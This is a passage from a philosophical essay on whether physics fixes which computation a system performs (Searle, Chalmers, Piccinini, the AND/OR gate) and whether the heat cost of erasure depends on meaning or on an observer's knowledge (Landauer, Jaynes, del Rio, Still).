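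Chalmers then found that his own requirement was too weak for automata without inputs, because any object with a clock and a dial would count as running all of them. A clock here is a part that reliably goes through a series of new states, and a dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's other settings supply physical states for the rules that the actual run didn't use. He concluded that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each can only follow a fixed path.

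Adding inputs makes it harder to assign computational states to an object arbitrarily, because what happens next then depends on what the object receives. But an object that also records all its inputs is in a different physical state after every possible history, so someone can again assign computational states to them as they like. With a dial and a recorder, a device that always outputs 0 would count as running a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. Chalmers found this counterintuitive but saw no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

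Chalmers's solution was to divide each state into parts, called substates, and require each to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. He calls the resulting model a combinatorial-state automaton. The mapping must still work when someone changes one part alone. An object could meet these conditions without really performing the computation only if every part recorded the previous states of all the parts. With three parts, its records would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers regards this as practically impossible and probably physically impossible. He admits that his definition would still, in principle, count such an object as performing the computation, and that it may wrongly exclude real computers that move data around in memory, since their substates don't stay in fixed regions.

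This convincingly answers the claim that Searle's wall runs WordStar, because the wall would need parts that would respond correctly to keys nobody pressed, and there is no reason to think it has them. But Chalmers accepts that most systems run more than one automaton, so an observer can still choose which to describe. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories of this kind do not rule out a weaker version of Putnam's result, because the laws of nature may allow one system to run several complex automata at once.

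In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) objects that transitions a machine never makes can't affect what it experiences. He imagines a robot that supposedly experiences red while its camera points at a red square. If the input never changes, one can delete the unused branches of its program one at a time until the robot follows a single fixed path. A simple counter, such as a car's odometer, could match that path under Putnam's mapping. Bishop finds it implausible that removing code that never runs could make the experience disappear.

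That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks running a program produces experience, but it doesn't show that a counter computes whatever the robot does. Ladyman's box shows the same sum as a real adding machine would, yet the two would handle other numbers differently.

### The AND gate that is also an OR gate

Chalmers's condition leaves some choices open even in very simple devices. Suppose a gate outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. Curtis-Trudel points out in *Computation in Context* that this is an AND gate if 5 volts stands for 1, and an OR gate if 0 volts stands for 1.

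| Inputs, in volts | Output, in volts | If 5 volts is 1 | If 0 volts is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 5 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

Both readings hold for every possible input, so we can't decide between them by considering states that did not occur. Most engineers now use the higher voltage for 1, but some early electronic computers used the lower.

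This freedom has limits. There are 16 possible rules for getting one binary output from two binary inputs. If all the wires use the same labels, the gate can follow only two of them, AND and OR. Choosing the labels for each wire separately raises the number to only eight. The gate can't be an "exclusive or" (XOR) gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, because XOR gives each output for two of the four possible input pairs, while this gate gives one output for three pairs and the other output for the fourth.

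Landauer's bound, the minimum heat, is the same whether the device is read as an AND gate or an OR gate. Suppose the four pairs of inputs are equally likely, and the output overwrites them, leaving no other record. An AND gate outputs 1 one time in four, which leaves 0.81 bits, so it loses 2 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits, as before. An OR gate outputs 1 three times in four, which also leaves 0.81 bits, so it loses the same amount.

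| Rule | Number of such rules | Can the gate follow it under some labels? | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR and others that single out one pair of inputs | 8 | Yes | 1.19 |
| XOR and its opposite | 2 | No | 1 |
| Copy or reverse one input and ignore the other | 4 | No | 1 |
| Give the same output whatever the inputs | 2 | No | 2 |

The minimum heat is the same under every reading the gate allows. If this gate overwrote equally likely inputs while releasing heat for only 1 bit, it would break the bound, whatever anyone called its voltages. The minimum depends on how many states the gate merges and how likely they are, not on their labels. If each input is at 5 volts nine times in ten, the gate loses only 0.24 bits, about a fifth of what it loses when the inputs are equally likely. Norton disputes Landauer's figures, but swapping the names 0 and 1 doesn't change his formula for the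 entropy of erasure either.

### Finding the digits in the mechanism

Besides swapping labels, an observer can choose how to group voltages. Suppose a component has three stable voltages: low, middle and high. It outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Someone who counts only high as 1 has an AND gate, and someone who counts both middle and high as 1 has an OR gate. If the nine possible pairs of inputs are equally likely and the output overwrites them, either description implies a loss of 1.33 bits. But the component actually loses 2.18 bits, because it also erases differences between voltages that each description ignores. The heat bound depends on all three voltages, so it gives no reason to prefer either grouping.

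Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, thinks the mechanism can determine the grouping. On his view, a computer manipulates "digits", which are physical states that its components respond to differently because of how the mechanism functions. These digits don't have to stand for anything. In the two-voltage gate, high and low are digits, and the rule "high if both are high, otherwise low" describes what the gate does with them, so AND and OR would be two names for the same physical operation.

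Lerchner objects that this only hides the mapmaker, who still has to group the states into an alphabet. But as Ma and Kanai argued, the parts of a working circuit do much of the grouping themselves. The three-voltage component taken alone supports Lerchner better, because it responds differently to each voltage and nothing about it favors two groups.

Piccinini also relies on the mechanism's function, which brings back the earlier dispute about what gives a part its function. Searle would say that a part has a function only for someone who values what it does, while Millikan would explain its function by the history of natural selection. An engineer's intentions can settle a gate's function, but then the function depends on a mind.

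Piccinini's later work with Neal Anderson emphasizes physical conditions more. Under their robust mapping account, a system computes only if a mapping from a detailed description of its physics meets several strict requirements. One requirement, physical-computational equivalence, is that the physical states carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states they represent. This would seem to rule out Chalmers's recorder, because its physical states record every past input, while the program states they are supposed to represent do not.

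The account applies to brains as well as machines because, for Anderson and Piccinini, a system's structure and abilities matter, not its origin. It also allows different materials to perform the same computation, much as people can send Morse code by sound or light. In both respects it improves on the simple idea of matching steps. But swapping 0 and 1 throughout leaves the amount of information unchanged, so the condition doesn't determine whether the gate is AND or OR.

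### Whether the symbols are in the physics

Searle expected philosophers to find a definition of computation under which a wall would not count as running the WordStar program. He mentioned possible requirements, such as causal connections between a program's states, but thought they would not solve the deeper problem that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. He compared computations to chairs. Explorers might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but an object functions as a chair only for people who use it or regard it as one. Similarly, he argued, scientists might find a pattern in a brain that matches a program, but the pattern would be a computation only if someone interpreted it that way.

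John Searle contrasted computers with carburetors. People define a carburetor by its physical effects, so nobody tries to make one out of pigeons. But they define a computer by its 0s and 1s, so trained pigeons could serve as one if someone could treat their pecks as symbols.

Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, examined four reasons for thinking that syntax depends on an observer: that the labels are arbitrary, that anything could run any program, that the brain would need a small interpreter inside it, and that symbols depend on consciousness. He concluded that the main premises of these arguments need more support, so the arguments need not trouble people who think computation is real. According to Preston's *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Endicott argued that even if a symbol is something that people can treat as a symbol, some ways of treating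 a thing are correct because of what it is like. For example, it is correct to treat the people at a symposium as adults.

Preston replies that labels are arbitrary in a narrower sense. Circuits limit which labels are possible, but it makes no difference which of those people choose. He thinks this is enough to show that computing is not an intrinsic property of machines. A heart can pump blood without anyone assigning anything to its parts, but he holds that a digital computer can't compute until someone has assigned binary digits to its physical states.

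He nevertheless rejects Searle's term "observer-relative", because once designers have made the assignment, what a machine computes is an objective fact that later observers can't change by thinking about it differently. He compares this with currency. Two countries could assign different values to identical notes, one dollar in one country and five pounds in the other, and it would still be a fact that each had done so.

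Preston is right about the labels, but whether physics can supply syntax depends on what "syntax" means. If syntax is a pattern, such as three equal voltages followed by a lower one, physics can supply it. Preston himself points out that birds flew in V-shaped formations before there was an alphabet. Physics can't supply syntax that has to consist of 0s and 1s, but the gate works without names for its voltages.

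### Many correct descriptions

Curtis-Trudel is willing to accept most of what Searle and Putnam claim, but he denies that it causes a problem. He grants that every sufficiently complex object implements every computational model under some mapping, because one can always group enough physical states and pair them with a program's states so that the structures match. Critics say that computation would then explain nothing. For example, if a robot runs every pathfinding program at once, knowing what it runs can't help anyone predict its route.

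He replies with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. A person asked to count a pile of playing cards may answer 52 if she counts cards and 1 if she counts packs. This doesn't make counting trivial, because the question has a definite answer once she knows what to count. He calls the computational equivalent a labeling scheme, which groups physical states into types and then assigns a symbol or value to each type. On his view, a system implements a program only relative to such a scheme.

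Under a fixed scheme, whether a group of neurons computes AND is an empirical question, and the answer may be no. An engineer also has good reasons to choose her scheme, because she built the circuit to have two reliable voltages. For brains, researchers need schemes that fit the anatomy and the behavior they want to explain.

This is a good defense of computational science. One can test a scheme by using it to predict a robot's next route, whereas Putnam's mapping, made to fit seven minutes of a rock's history, predicts nothing about the eighth. But the comparison with cards doesn't fully answer Searle, who could say that each scheme is useful because of somebody's purposes. Curtis-Trudel shows that the choice of scheme need not be arbitrary, but the choice could still depend on a person, and he leaves open whether any scheme is privileged by nature.

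### When someone is informed

Maroney and Timpson think that a person should come into the account, and that physics still has work to do. They start from the verb "inform" and treat information as what someone gets when somebody informs them of something. A physical process therefore counts as information processing only if it meets five conditions:

- It has suitable physical states to represent the logical ones.
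- Someone can reliably put it into each starting state.
- It would produce the correct output for every input, including inputs that nobody tried.
- Someone can read the result in a form they can perceive.
- It can tolerate the errors that will inevitably occur.

The people who set a logic gate's inputs and read its outputs decide which voltage is 1. Until someone uses the gate, it could be an AND gate or an OR gate but isn't operating as either. The water in Niagara Falls moves in so many complicated ways that some of its movements probably match the steps of any calculation, but nobody sets the water's starting state or reads an answer from it.

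The conditions also show how much of the work can lie in the decoding. In what Maroney and Timpson call stationary computing, an object sits there while someone relabels its states as the answers to a problem. To choose the right labels, she must already have solved the problem, or use a code book whose decoding amounts to the calculation. Someone who tried to use Searle's wall as a word processor would have the same difficulty, because the decoding would have to do nearly everything that WordStar does. This objection applies whether or not the decoder is conscious, since decoding takes time and energy for a machine too.

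Suppose random movements in a cloud of dust assembled a working laptop, which typed out a chapter of a book and fell into a black hole. Their account has the surprising result that the laptop processed no information, because it informed nobody, even though space travelers could have used it like any other laptop if they had rescued it. Their account also requires that stored data remain accessible to someone in the future. By this standard, the memory still stores 1,000 digits, because the technician can read them, but it still stores a letter only if someone will eventually decipher it.

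It is also unclear who counts as "someone". A thermostat seems to inform a boiler that the room is cold. Maroney and Timpson see a danger of circularity in explaining information by appeal to agents, because physicists often define agents as systems that gather and use information. They consider a strict answer, that information in a thermostat is only a metaphor or analogy, and a more liberal one, that the boiler uses the thermostat as a person uses a thermometer. On the liberal answer, the description is valid if a person could take the boiler's place without changing the process. They worry that this might apply to almost anything. If one accepts it, the account still needs a user to settle which gate is which, but the user need not have a mind.

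### What computation lets a machine do

Another reply to Lerchner, from 2026, is that a machine can use the results of its computations to act. Signals in a robot can close a gripper around a cup, and robots that plan and choose their actions change the world by processing their internal models of it. This reply is meant to refute the idea that manipulating symbols has no physical effects.

Lerchner can correctly answer that the voltage closes the gripper, whatever the symbols mean, but the robot still weakens his melody example. If the voltages drive a loudspeaker, they produce Beethoven, and reading them as stock prices doesn't explain the sound. If they drive a program that buys shares, reading them as stock prices explains what happens instead. In each case the rest of the machine determines which differences between voltages matter. This doesn't settle which voltage should be called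 "1" or show that the machine experiences the music.

### What is left to choose

Physics rules out most mappings between physical states and symbols if the mappings must use fixed rules, cover untried inputs and leave the computing to the system itself. It doesn't determine which labels to use when several labelings preserve the same pattern. Choosing which voltage counts as 0 and which as 1 is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which is a matter of convention although the temperature is not. But 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature, whereas swapping 0 and 1 can change a gate's description from AND to OR, which are different logical rules. A description that avoids choosing between them has to refer to high and low voltages instead.

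Searle and Lerchner can still claim that symbols need someone to assign them, but not that an object's physics lets it run every program. Dretske can say that relabeling preserves correlations. If every digit in the archivist's duplicate were flipped, 99% of the digits would differ from the original instead of 1%, but the duplicate and the original would still share 919 bits.

People who think meaning needs only a user can say that the user does the grouping, as a cell does with its triplets. Landauer's followers can point out that the minimum heat is the same under every relabeling, so it is as independent of interpretation as the voltages are. These arguments don't weaken the position of Landauer's critics, because none of them depends on where the heat comes from.

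The letter is harder to interpret than the gate. Its 32 signs can be matched one-to-one with those of another script in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. An archivist who knew the language and had lost only the script would find that almost all of these give nonsense. If half of the letter's 1,000 bits are redundant, as estimated earlier, only about one in 2⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of that length would make sense, so the correct reading would almost certainly be the only sensible one. A reader who knows enough about the language can therefore work out the labels from the pattern itself.

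But the pattern doesn't determine the language. If one community used a sentence to declare love and another used the same sentence to demand payment, the difference would lie in how their members used the words. Millikan would explain that difference by the history of how writers and readers responded to the signs, which is part of the physical world but outside the memory. Searle would explain it by what the writers consciously meant.

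## Whether the energy cost depends on meaning, or on what an observer knows

Nothing inside the memory determines what the letter means, but the heat released by a reset depends only on the memory, its surroundings and the machine that resets it. The thermodynamic argument about information therefore depends on whether meaning, or somebody's knowledge, can change the amount of heat.

### The letter and a page of noise

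Suppose the technician wants to reuse the memory and sets all 1,000 cells to 0 in a room at 300 kelvin. Landauer's bound at that temperature is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per random bit, so erasing the letter takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. This assumes the bits are random relative to the machine, meaning that nothing in its design or memory favors one arrangement over another. The minimum energy is the same for a love letter, an invoice and the results of 1,000 coin tosses.

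If the lost language were as redundant as English, letters of this length would have about 500 bits of entropy on average, and a machine designed to use the language's statistics could in principle reset them for about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules each. Some of those statistics exist because people seldom write nonsense. Meaning can therefore affect the heat indirectly, by making some arrangements of signs more common than others. But if a program produced meaningless strings of signs with the same probabilities, the memories storing them would take just as little energy to reset.

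The technician could also destroy the letter without resetting the memory. Maroney, in *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility*, describes a memory in which each bit is an atom on one side of a partition. If the technician removes the partitions, waits for the atoms to wander and puts the partitions back, the memory holds noise instead of the letter. In principle this takes no work and releases no heat. Resetting the memory would then release at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules of heat, the same minimum as if it still held the letter. So the heat comes from putting the memory into a standard state, not from losing the letter.

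The extra entropy that Norton thinks a real machine must create to finish each step doesn't depend on meaning either.

### Resetting a state that is already on record

Now suppose a second chip holds an exact copy of the letter. A circuit connects the two memories and flips each cell of the first if the matching cell of the second holds a 1. This sets every cell of the first memory to 0 and leaves the copy unchanged. Running the circuit again would restore the letter. No two states of the pair have merged, so the minimum heat is zero.

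In Lairez's terms, the circuit has erased data but no information. The lecture notes *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) likewise hold that an erasure has not succeeded if whoever performed it still has a copy. If the technician later resets the duplicate too, and no third copy exists, that reset requires at least the full 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

Landauer noticed in 1961 that one can set a bit to 1 without using energy by having two routines, one that flips a 0 and one that leaves a 1 alone. He set this possibility aside because computers usually handle data in the same way whatever the data are. A single routine that works on any bit has to bring both starting states to the same end state. Flipping alone can't do this, because it also turns a 1 into a 0. A machine that chooses between the two routines doesn't need such a routine, but some part of it must already be in a different state depending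 on the bit's value.

In a letter to the magazine Inference (2019), the physicists Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan used this point against Norton. They argued that an operator who picks the right routine acts as a memory in another part of the computer, so the data have only moved. Norton replied that they were generalizing from familiar computers and had not shown that every possible eraser must work that way. Jordan and Manikandan have the stronger argument, for the same reason that Ladyman and Robertson do in the dispute about checking a molecule's position. It is still fair for Norton to ask for a general proof, but asking for one doesn't show that an eraser could choose correctly without a record.

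An imperfect duplicate saves most of the energy. If one digit in a hundred is wrong, the circuit leaves the first memory full of 0s except for about ten 1s, which mark where the copies disagreed. Nobody knows in advance where the 1s will be. Their positions have 81 bits of entropy, so resetting the memory releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat.

*Thermodynamic efficiency of communication channels* (2026) calculates that overwriting one system without using another that is correlated with it, such as the duplicate here, wastes at least their mutual information, which is 919 bits in this case. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* explains why this is waste, while the heat from resetting isolated random bits need not be. Moving isolated random bits from a memory into the surroundings can leave total entropy unchanged, and one could then run the process backwards to recover the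 work. But if the bits are correlated with something elsewhere, the random motion of the surroundings permanently destroys the correlation, and total entropy rises.

| Duplicate of the letter | Does the machine use it? | Minimum heat, in joules | Part that using the duplicate would have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |
| Perfect | No | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Perfect | Yes | 0 | 0 |
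| One digit in 100 wrong | No | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One digit in 100 wrong | Yes | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0 |

In all of these cases, the heat depends on whether the two memories match and whether the machine uses the match, not on whether anyone understands the letter.

### Knowledge that no one could read

del Rio, Åberg and colleagues (2010), in *The thermodynamic meaning of negative entropy*, give the general rule:

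W = H(S|O) kT ln 2

Here W is the work needed to reset a system S, and H(S|O) is the conditional entropy of S given the contents of the observer's memory O. They illustrate it with a particle whose spin can point up or down. Alice knows that it points up, so she flips it without doing any work. Bob doesn't know which way it points. He puts the particle in contact with a heat bath and slowly strengthens a magnetic field, which raises the energy of the "up" state until the particle is almost never in it. This takes kT ln 2 of work. He can then isolate the particle and switch off the field without doing any more work.

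The work W needed to reset a particle depends on the observer's memory as well as on the particle. Del Rio and colleagues explain that anyone who resets a system has to design a procedure around what they know of it.

The rule has a stranger consequence in quantum physics, where conditional entropy can be negative. Two particles can be entangled so that their joint state is completely definite although each particle alone is completely random. The pair then has 0 bits of entropy, and each particle has 1. If one particle is the system and the other is in the memory of a third observer, Quasimodo, the conditional entropy is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. This can't happen with ordinary records, because the state of two coins together can't be less uncertain than the state of one alone.

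Quasimodo can gain work by resetting the particle:

1. He treats the entangled pair as a two-bit system in a known state. Letting it become random in contact with a heat bath yields 2kT ln 2 of work.
2. He resets the system's particle as Bob did, which takes kT ln 2.
3. He has gained kT ln 2, and the particle is in its standard state.

His memory particle looks random on its own both before and after the procedure, so he loses nothing that his memory recorded about other things. But the procedure uses up the entanglement, so he can't repeat it. The review *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2015) compares the entanglement to fuel. The second law still holds because the loss of correlation offsets the gain.

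The formula gives an average over many resets. For a single reset, del Rio and colleagues prove that the work has only a small probability of exceeding a limit. Reducing that probability to 3% raises the limit by about 20kT ln 2, which would be a large increase for one bit but only 2% for a memory of 1,000 bits.

If Quasimodo measured his memory, he would learn which way the system's spin pointed and would know as much as Alice. But the measurement would destroy the entanglement, and the conditional entropy would rise from −1 to 0. He could then reset the particle without doing work, but he could no longer gain work from the reset. The "knowledge" in the formula therefore allows the most work to be gained when nobody has read it, which suggests that it is a physical relation between two systems rather than something a person is aware of.

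### Two kinds of argon

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes made the best-known case that entropy depends on what people know. His paper *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992) starts from a puzzle about mixing. If two different gases fill equal halves of a box and someone removes the partition, the entropy rises by nR ln 2, where n is the number of moles and R is the gas constant. The rise is the same however similar the two gases are, but if both halves hold the same gas, the entropy doesn't rise.

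Jaynes imagined that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically except that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element called whifnium. If physicists today mixed the two, they would report that the entropy had not changed, and they would be correct for every measurement they could make. Suppose someone in the next century has a whifnium piston. A2 passes through it but A1 doesn't, so A1 pushes the piston as it expands into the whole box. With half a mole of each kind at 300 kelvin, this yields about 860 joules. A second piston, made of an element that lets only A1 through, yields another 860. The total is the temperature times the entropy of mixing, as the formula predicts.

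An observer who has never heard of the two kinds of argon would think the experiment broke the second law, because the argon seems to end in the state it started in, yet about 1,700 joules of heat from the surroundings have turned into work. An informed observer sees that the argon's entropy has risen by enough to offset the entropy the surroundings lost. A third observer, who knew that A2 was itself a mixture, could surprise the second with another apparent violation. Jaynes concluded that the second law holds only for the quantities that experimenters have chosen to measure and control, and that two people can assign different entropies to the same arrangement of atoms without either being wrong.

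He denied that this makes entropy a matter of opinion. He pointed out that the number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, but it depends on how much they know about fish. He also wrote that the new knowledge corresponds to "our greater capabilities of control over the physical process".

This remark weakens the case that an observer with a mind is needed. Knowledge matters here because people use it to build pistons. A chemist who knew all about whifnium but had none would get no work from the mixing. Someone who fitted a whifnium piston thinking it was steel would still see it move. Both of Jaynes's observers would measure the same flow of heat, and they disagree only about how to account for it.

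Lairez draws a stronger conclusion from the same puzzle. He argues that the observer's view of which differences are relevant is a convention, and that physicists can resolve the puzzle only by bringing the observer back in. Somebody does decide whether to keep track of the two kinds of argon, but the work depends on whether a given piston lets A2 through, which that decision doesn't determine.

McGlynn (2025) thinks most physicists have forgotten Jaynes's approach, and restates it for students and teachers. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) also treats entropy as a measure of ignorance and uses it to connect information with the work available from mixing. Physics World's *Quantum mechanics gives new insights into the Gibbs paradox* reports a theoretical result that quantum effects allow more work than is possible classically.

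### Whether the observer must be a mind

Neal Anderson, who developed the robust mapping account with Piccinini, has tried to define information in a way that gives the observer a definite place in the physics. *Information as a physical quantity* (Anderson 2017) calls it observer-local referential information. It is "referential" because it is about something else, and "observer-local" because it belongs to what a particular observer has at hand. The archivist's duplicate would be a natural example, since she has it and it is about the letter in the other chip.

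In *Landauer's limit and the physicality of information* (2018), Anderson uses this definition to derive a general form of Landauer's bound from quantum mechanics and to clarify the dispute about known and unknown data. An unconditional erasure treats every state the same way, while a conditional one depends on the state. On this approach, calling data "known" describes an observer's physical situation, and one can calculate the minimum heat without asking what the observer thinks.

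The example of the duplicate doesn't require a mind. The chip controls the reset whether or not anybody remembers it exists. Now suppose the archivist has memorized all 1,000 digits but the machine has no connection to her. The machine must reset every cell the same way, so her knowledge saves no energy. If she types the digits in, her brain and hands do what the wires did before.

del Rio and colleagues draw their observer as a machine with a memory. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* takes a more psychological approach, in which entropy measures how surprised someone would expect to be on learning a system's state. But even there, the one who knows can be an "engineered artifact" or a purely hypothetical reasoner.

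Searle could say that a chip knows nothing, so calling it an observer is a metaphor. He would be right, but the saving in heat would be the same whatever we called the chip. He could also point out that a person wired the chips together, but evolution can produce such connections too. When one strand of a cell's DNA is damaged, enzymes repair it using the other strand as a template, so the state of one strand determines what happens to the other.

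### Whose probabilities count

A bit's entropy depends on its probabilities, and Norton holds that the probabilities of a stored bit only express somebody's ignorance. If so, the minimum heat might still depend on a mind. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2016), in *Dependence of dissipation on the initial distribution over states*, made it possible to separate what people believe from what the machine does. They considered a fixed physical process that wastes the least energy when its starting states occur with probabilities q₀. If the actual probabilities are r₀, the extra waste, in units of kT ln 2, is

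D(r₀‖q₀) − D(r₁‖q₁)

where r₁ and q₁ are the probabilities at the end of the process. D measures how different two sets of probabilities are:

D(r‖q) = Σ r log₂ (r/q)

A reset takes every starting state to the same end state, so r₁ and q₁ are identical and the second term is 0. Suppose a reset designed for bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1 is used on bits that are 0 nine times in ten. The extra waste is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits' worth. Each bit has only 0.47 bits of entropy, but resetting it releases a full bit's worth of heat, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

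The same formula covers other mismatches. The figures below assume a reset that is perfectly efficient for the odds its designer had in mind.

| Designed for (0s : 1s) | Actual odds (0s : 1s) | Average heat per bit, in units of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 | 1 |
| 50 : 50 | 90 : 10 | 1 |
| 90 : 10 | 90 : 10 | 0.47 |
| 90 : 10 | 50 : 50 | 1.74 |
| 90 : 10 | 10 : 90 | 3.00 |

Sliding the partition before removing it, as in the procedure contrasted with Norton's calculation, achieves the 0.47 figure. Maroney stresses that nobody has to find out where the atom is, since the machine only has to be designed for the odds of the atom being on each side.

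If two technicians watch the same machine reset the same bits, they will measure the same heat, even if one believes 0 and 1 are equally likely and the other believes the odds are 90 to 10. The heat depends on how often each value actually occurs and on the machine's design. A technician's belief can change the heat only if she rebuilds the machine to suit it, and if the belief is wrong, the new machine may waste more energy than the old one.

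Engineers seldom know the frequencies. Maroney points out that they can't simply assume even odds everywhere, because the output of one operation is often the input of the next, and an AND gate with random inputs outputs a 1 only a quarter of the time. *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of uncertain stochastic processes* (2022) considers a computer with several users, each of whom runs it on different data. The best single design suits the average of their frequencies. If one user's bits are 0 nine times in ten and another's are 1 nine times in ten, the average is even odds, and the machine wastes 0.53 bits' worth of energy on every bit for both. No design can avoid this unless the machine has access to the user's identity, which then works as a record, as the duplicate did.

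Researchers have extended the formula to quantum processes, as *Dependence of integrated, instantaneous, and fluctuating entropy production on the initial state* (2021) describes, and applied it to whole programs. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) calculates the wasted energy at each step of a program that reconstructs messages with missing digits. The waste varies with how often digits go missing and how likely each message is, and the calculation doesn't use the messages' meaning. One figure it gives is 0.224 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 78 times kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin.

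An observer's ignorance does matter when experimenters have to infer a system's state from a few measurements, as they often do. Xiao, Jiang and Liu (2025), in *Going beyond Landauer*, assume the most uncertain state that fits the measurements, and show that its entropy exceeds the actual state's entropy by D. For example, someone who knew nothing about the uneven bits would assume even odds and estimate their entropy at 1 bit instead of 0.47. The difference, again 0.53 bits, is an error in her estimate, and it becomes heat only if she builds a machine that relies on the estimate.

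A single letter is a harder case than a long series of bits, because it has no frequencies. A machine could be built to flip exactly those cells that hold a 1 in this letter. It could reset this letter without having to release any heat, but it would turn any other letter into gibberish, and its wiring would effectively contain a copy of the text. So the minimum heat for one letter isn't defined until someone specifies which other letters the machine must also be able to reset. Similarly, what tree rings indicate depends on which trees one compares. Once the set of letters or trees is fixed, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

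### Memory that does not predict

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) provides the best evidence for a link between heat and significance. It studied systems that respond to a changing signal, as a sensor responds to light, and found that they waste energy when they store information that doesn't help predict the signal.

Time runs in steps. First the signal changes, which does work on the system. Then the system settles into a new state in contact with a heat bath. Still and colleagues call the mutual information between the system's state and the present signal its memory, and the mutual information between the same state and the next signal its predictive power. The difference between them is memory that doesn't predict, which they call "nostalgia". They proved that the average work wasted when the signal changes is

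W = kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive power)

with both quantities in bits. While the system's state matches the signal, a suitable device could in principle get work from the match. When the signal changes, part of the match disappears, and the chance to get that work disappears with it.

Suppose a light is equally often on and off, and a sensor's state matches it 90% of the time. The sensor's memory is 0.53 bits. The waste then depends on how steady the light is:

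| How the light behaves | Memory, in bits | Predictive power, in bits | Waste per step, in units of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Stays the same nine steps in ten | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Is random at every step | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

Over a series of steps, the total nostalgia is only a lower bound on the wasted energy, because the system can also waste energy while it settles. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found in simple models that nostalgia accounts for all the waste when the signal changes very slowly. Still and colleagues also used their result to strengthen Landauer's bound, showing that the heat must account for the nostalgia as well as the entropy that the system loses. A device with a memory can therefore reach Landauer's limit only if it predicts as well as its memory allows.

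Still and colleagues suggest that this may matter in living things. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the fuel that drives many molecular machines, releases about 0.5 electronvolts, and kT at room temperature is about 0.025. One molecule could therefore supply enough energy for about 29 bits of nostalgia. The saving is small, but it might matter in molecular machines that waste very little energy, such as the rotary motor F₁-ATPase, which they cite as coming close to 100% efficiency.

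Here, unlike in the other cases, the heat depends on whether a memory is useful. But helping to predict something isn't enough to give a memory meaning. The warmth of a stone in the sun helps predict that the sun will still be shining a minute later. The theorem applies to the stone as well as to a sensor, although the prediction makes no difference to the stone. The waste would also stay the same if the light in the example were replaced by a predator that came and went with the same probabilities, even though a flickering light is harmless to a mouse and a predator could kill it.

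Djordjevic, who accepts that useless memory is wasteful, calls prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. In his example of three artificial agents, the one that learns the right rule and the one that memorizes only noise each carry out 16 erasures during training, while the one that memorizes everything carries out 24. At 300 kelvin, the first two therefore each release at least 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat, although the one that memorizes noise has learned nothing useful. These figures come from counting erasures, not from measuring heat, but they show why the minimum can be the same for a useful bit and a useless one.

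Meaning doesn't always require prediction either. The formula compares the present signal only with the next one. If a bird sees where it has buried a seed and then looks at something else, its memory of the spot counts as nostalgia by this measure, even if that memory keeps it alive in winter. A report of an ancient flood can mean something to a reader without helping her predict the weather.

The theorem also depends on conditions that organisms often don't meet. Still and colleagues assume that the system has no effect on the signal. But a bacterium that swims toward food changes the concentrations it will sense next, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the cases where information is most obviously useful. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) adds that the proof assumes a constant temperature and that the sensor's free energy falls as it settles.

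Energy efficiency could still help explain how meaningful memories arose. If natural selection favors organisms that waste less energy, it may favor memories that predict, and some of these may come to matter for survival. But on the user-based view, they would be meaningful because they matter for survival, and the pressure to waste less energy would be only one of those that produced them.

### The energy spent on interpreting

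Interpretation uses energy, but this shows only that reading is a physical process. It doesn't show that information needs an interpreter, just as the energy used to mine coal doesn't show that coal needs miners to exist. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the brain of a person who could read the letter in 20 seconds would use about 400 joules, some 10²⁰ times the minimum for resetting the memory. She would have used most of that energy anyway, just by staying alive.

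One could try to find a cost that belongs to interpretation alone. Rao (2025), in *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation*, calculates the least work an agent needs to make a measurement, update its beliefs and clear its working memory for the next one:

W ≥ kT ln 2 × (I + H)

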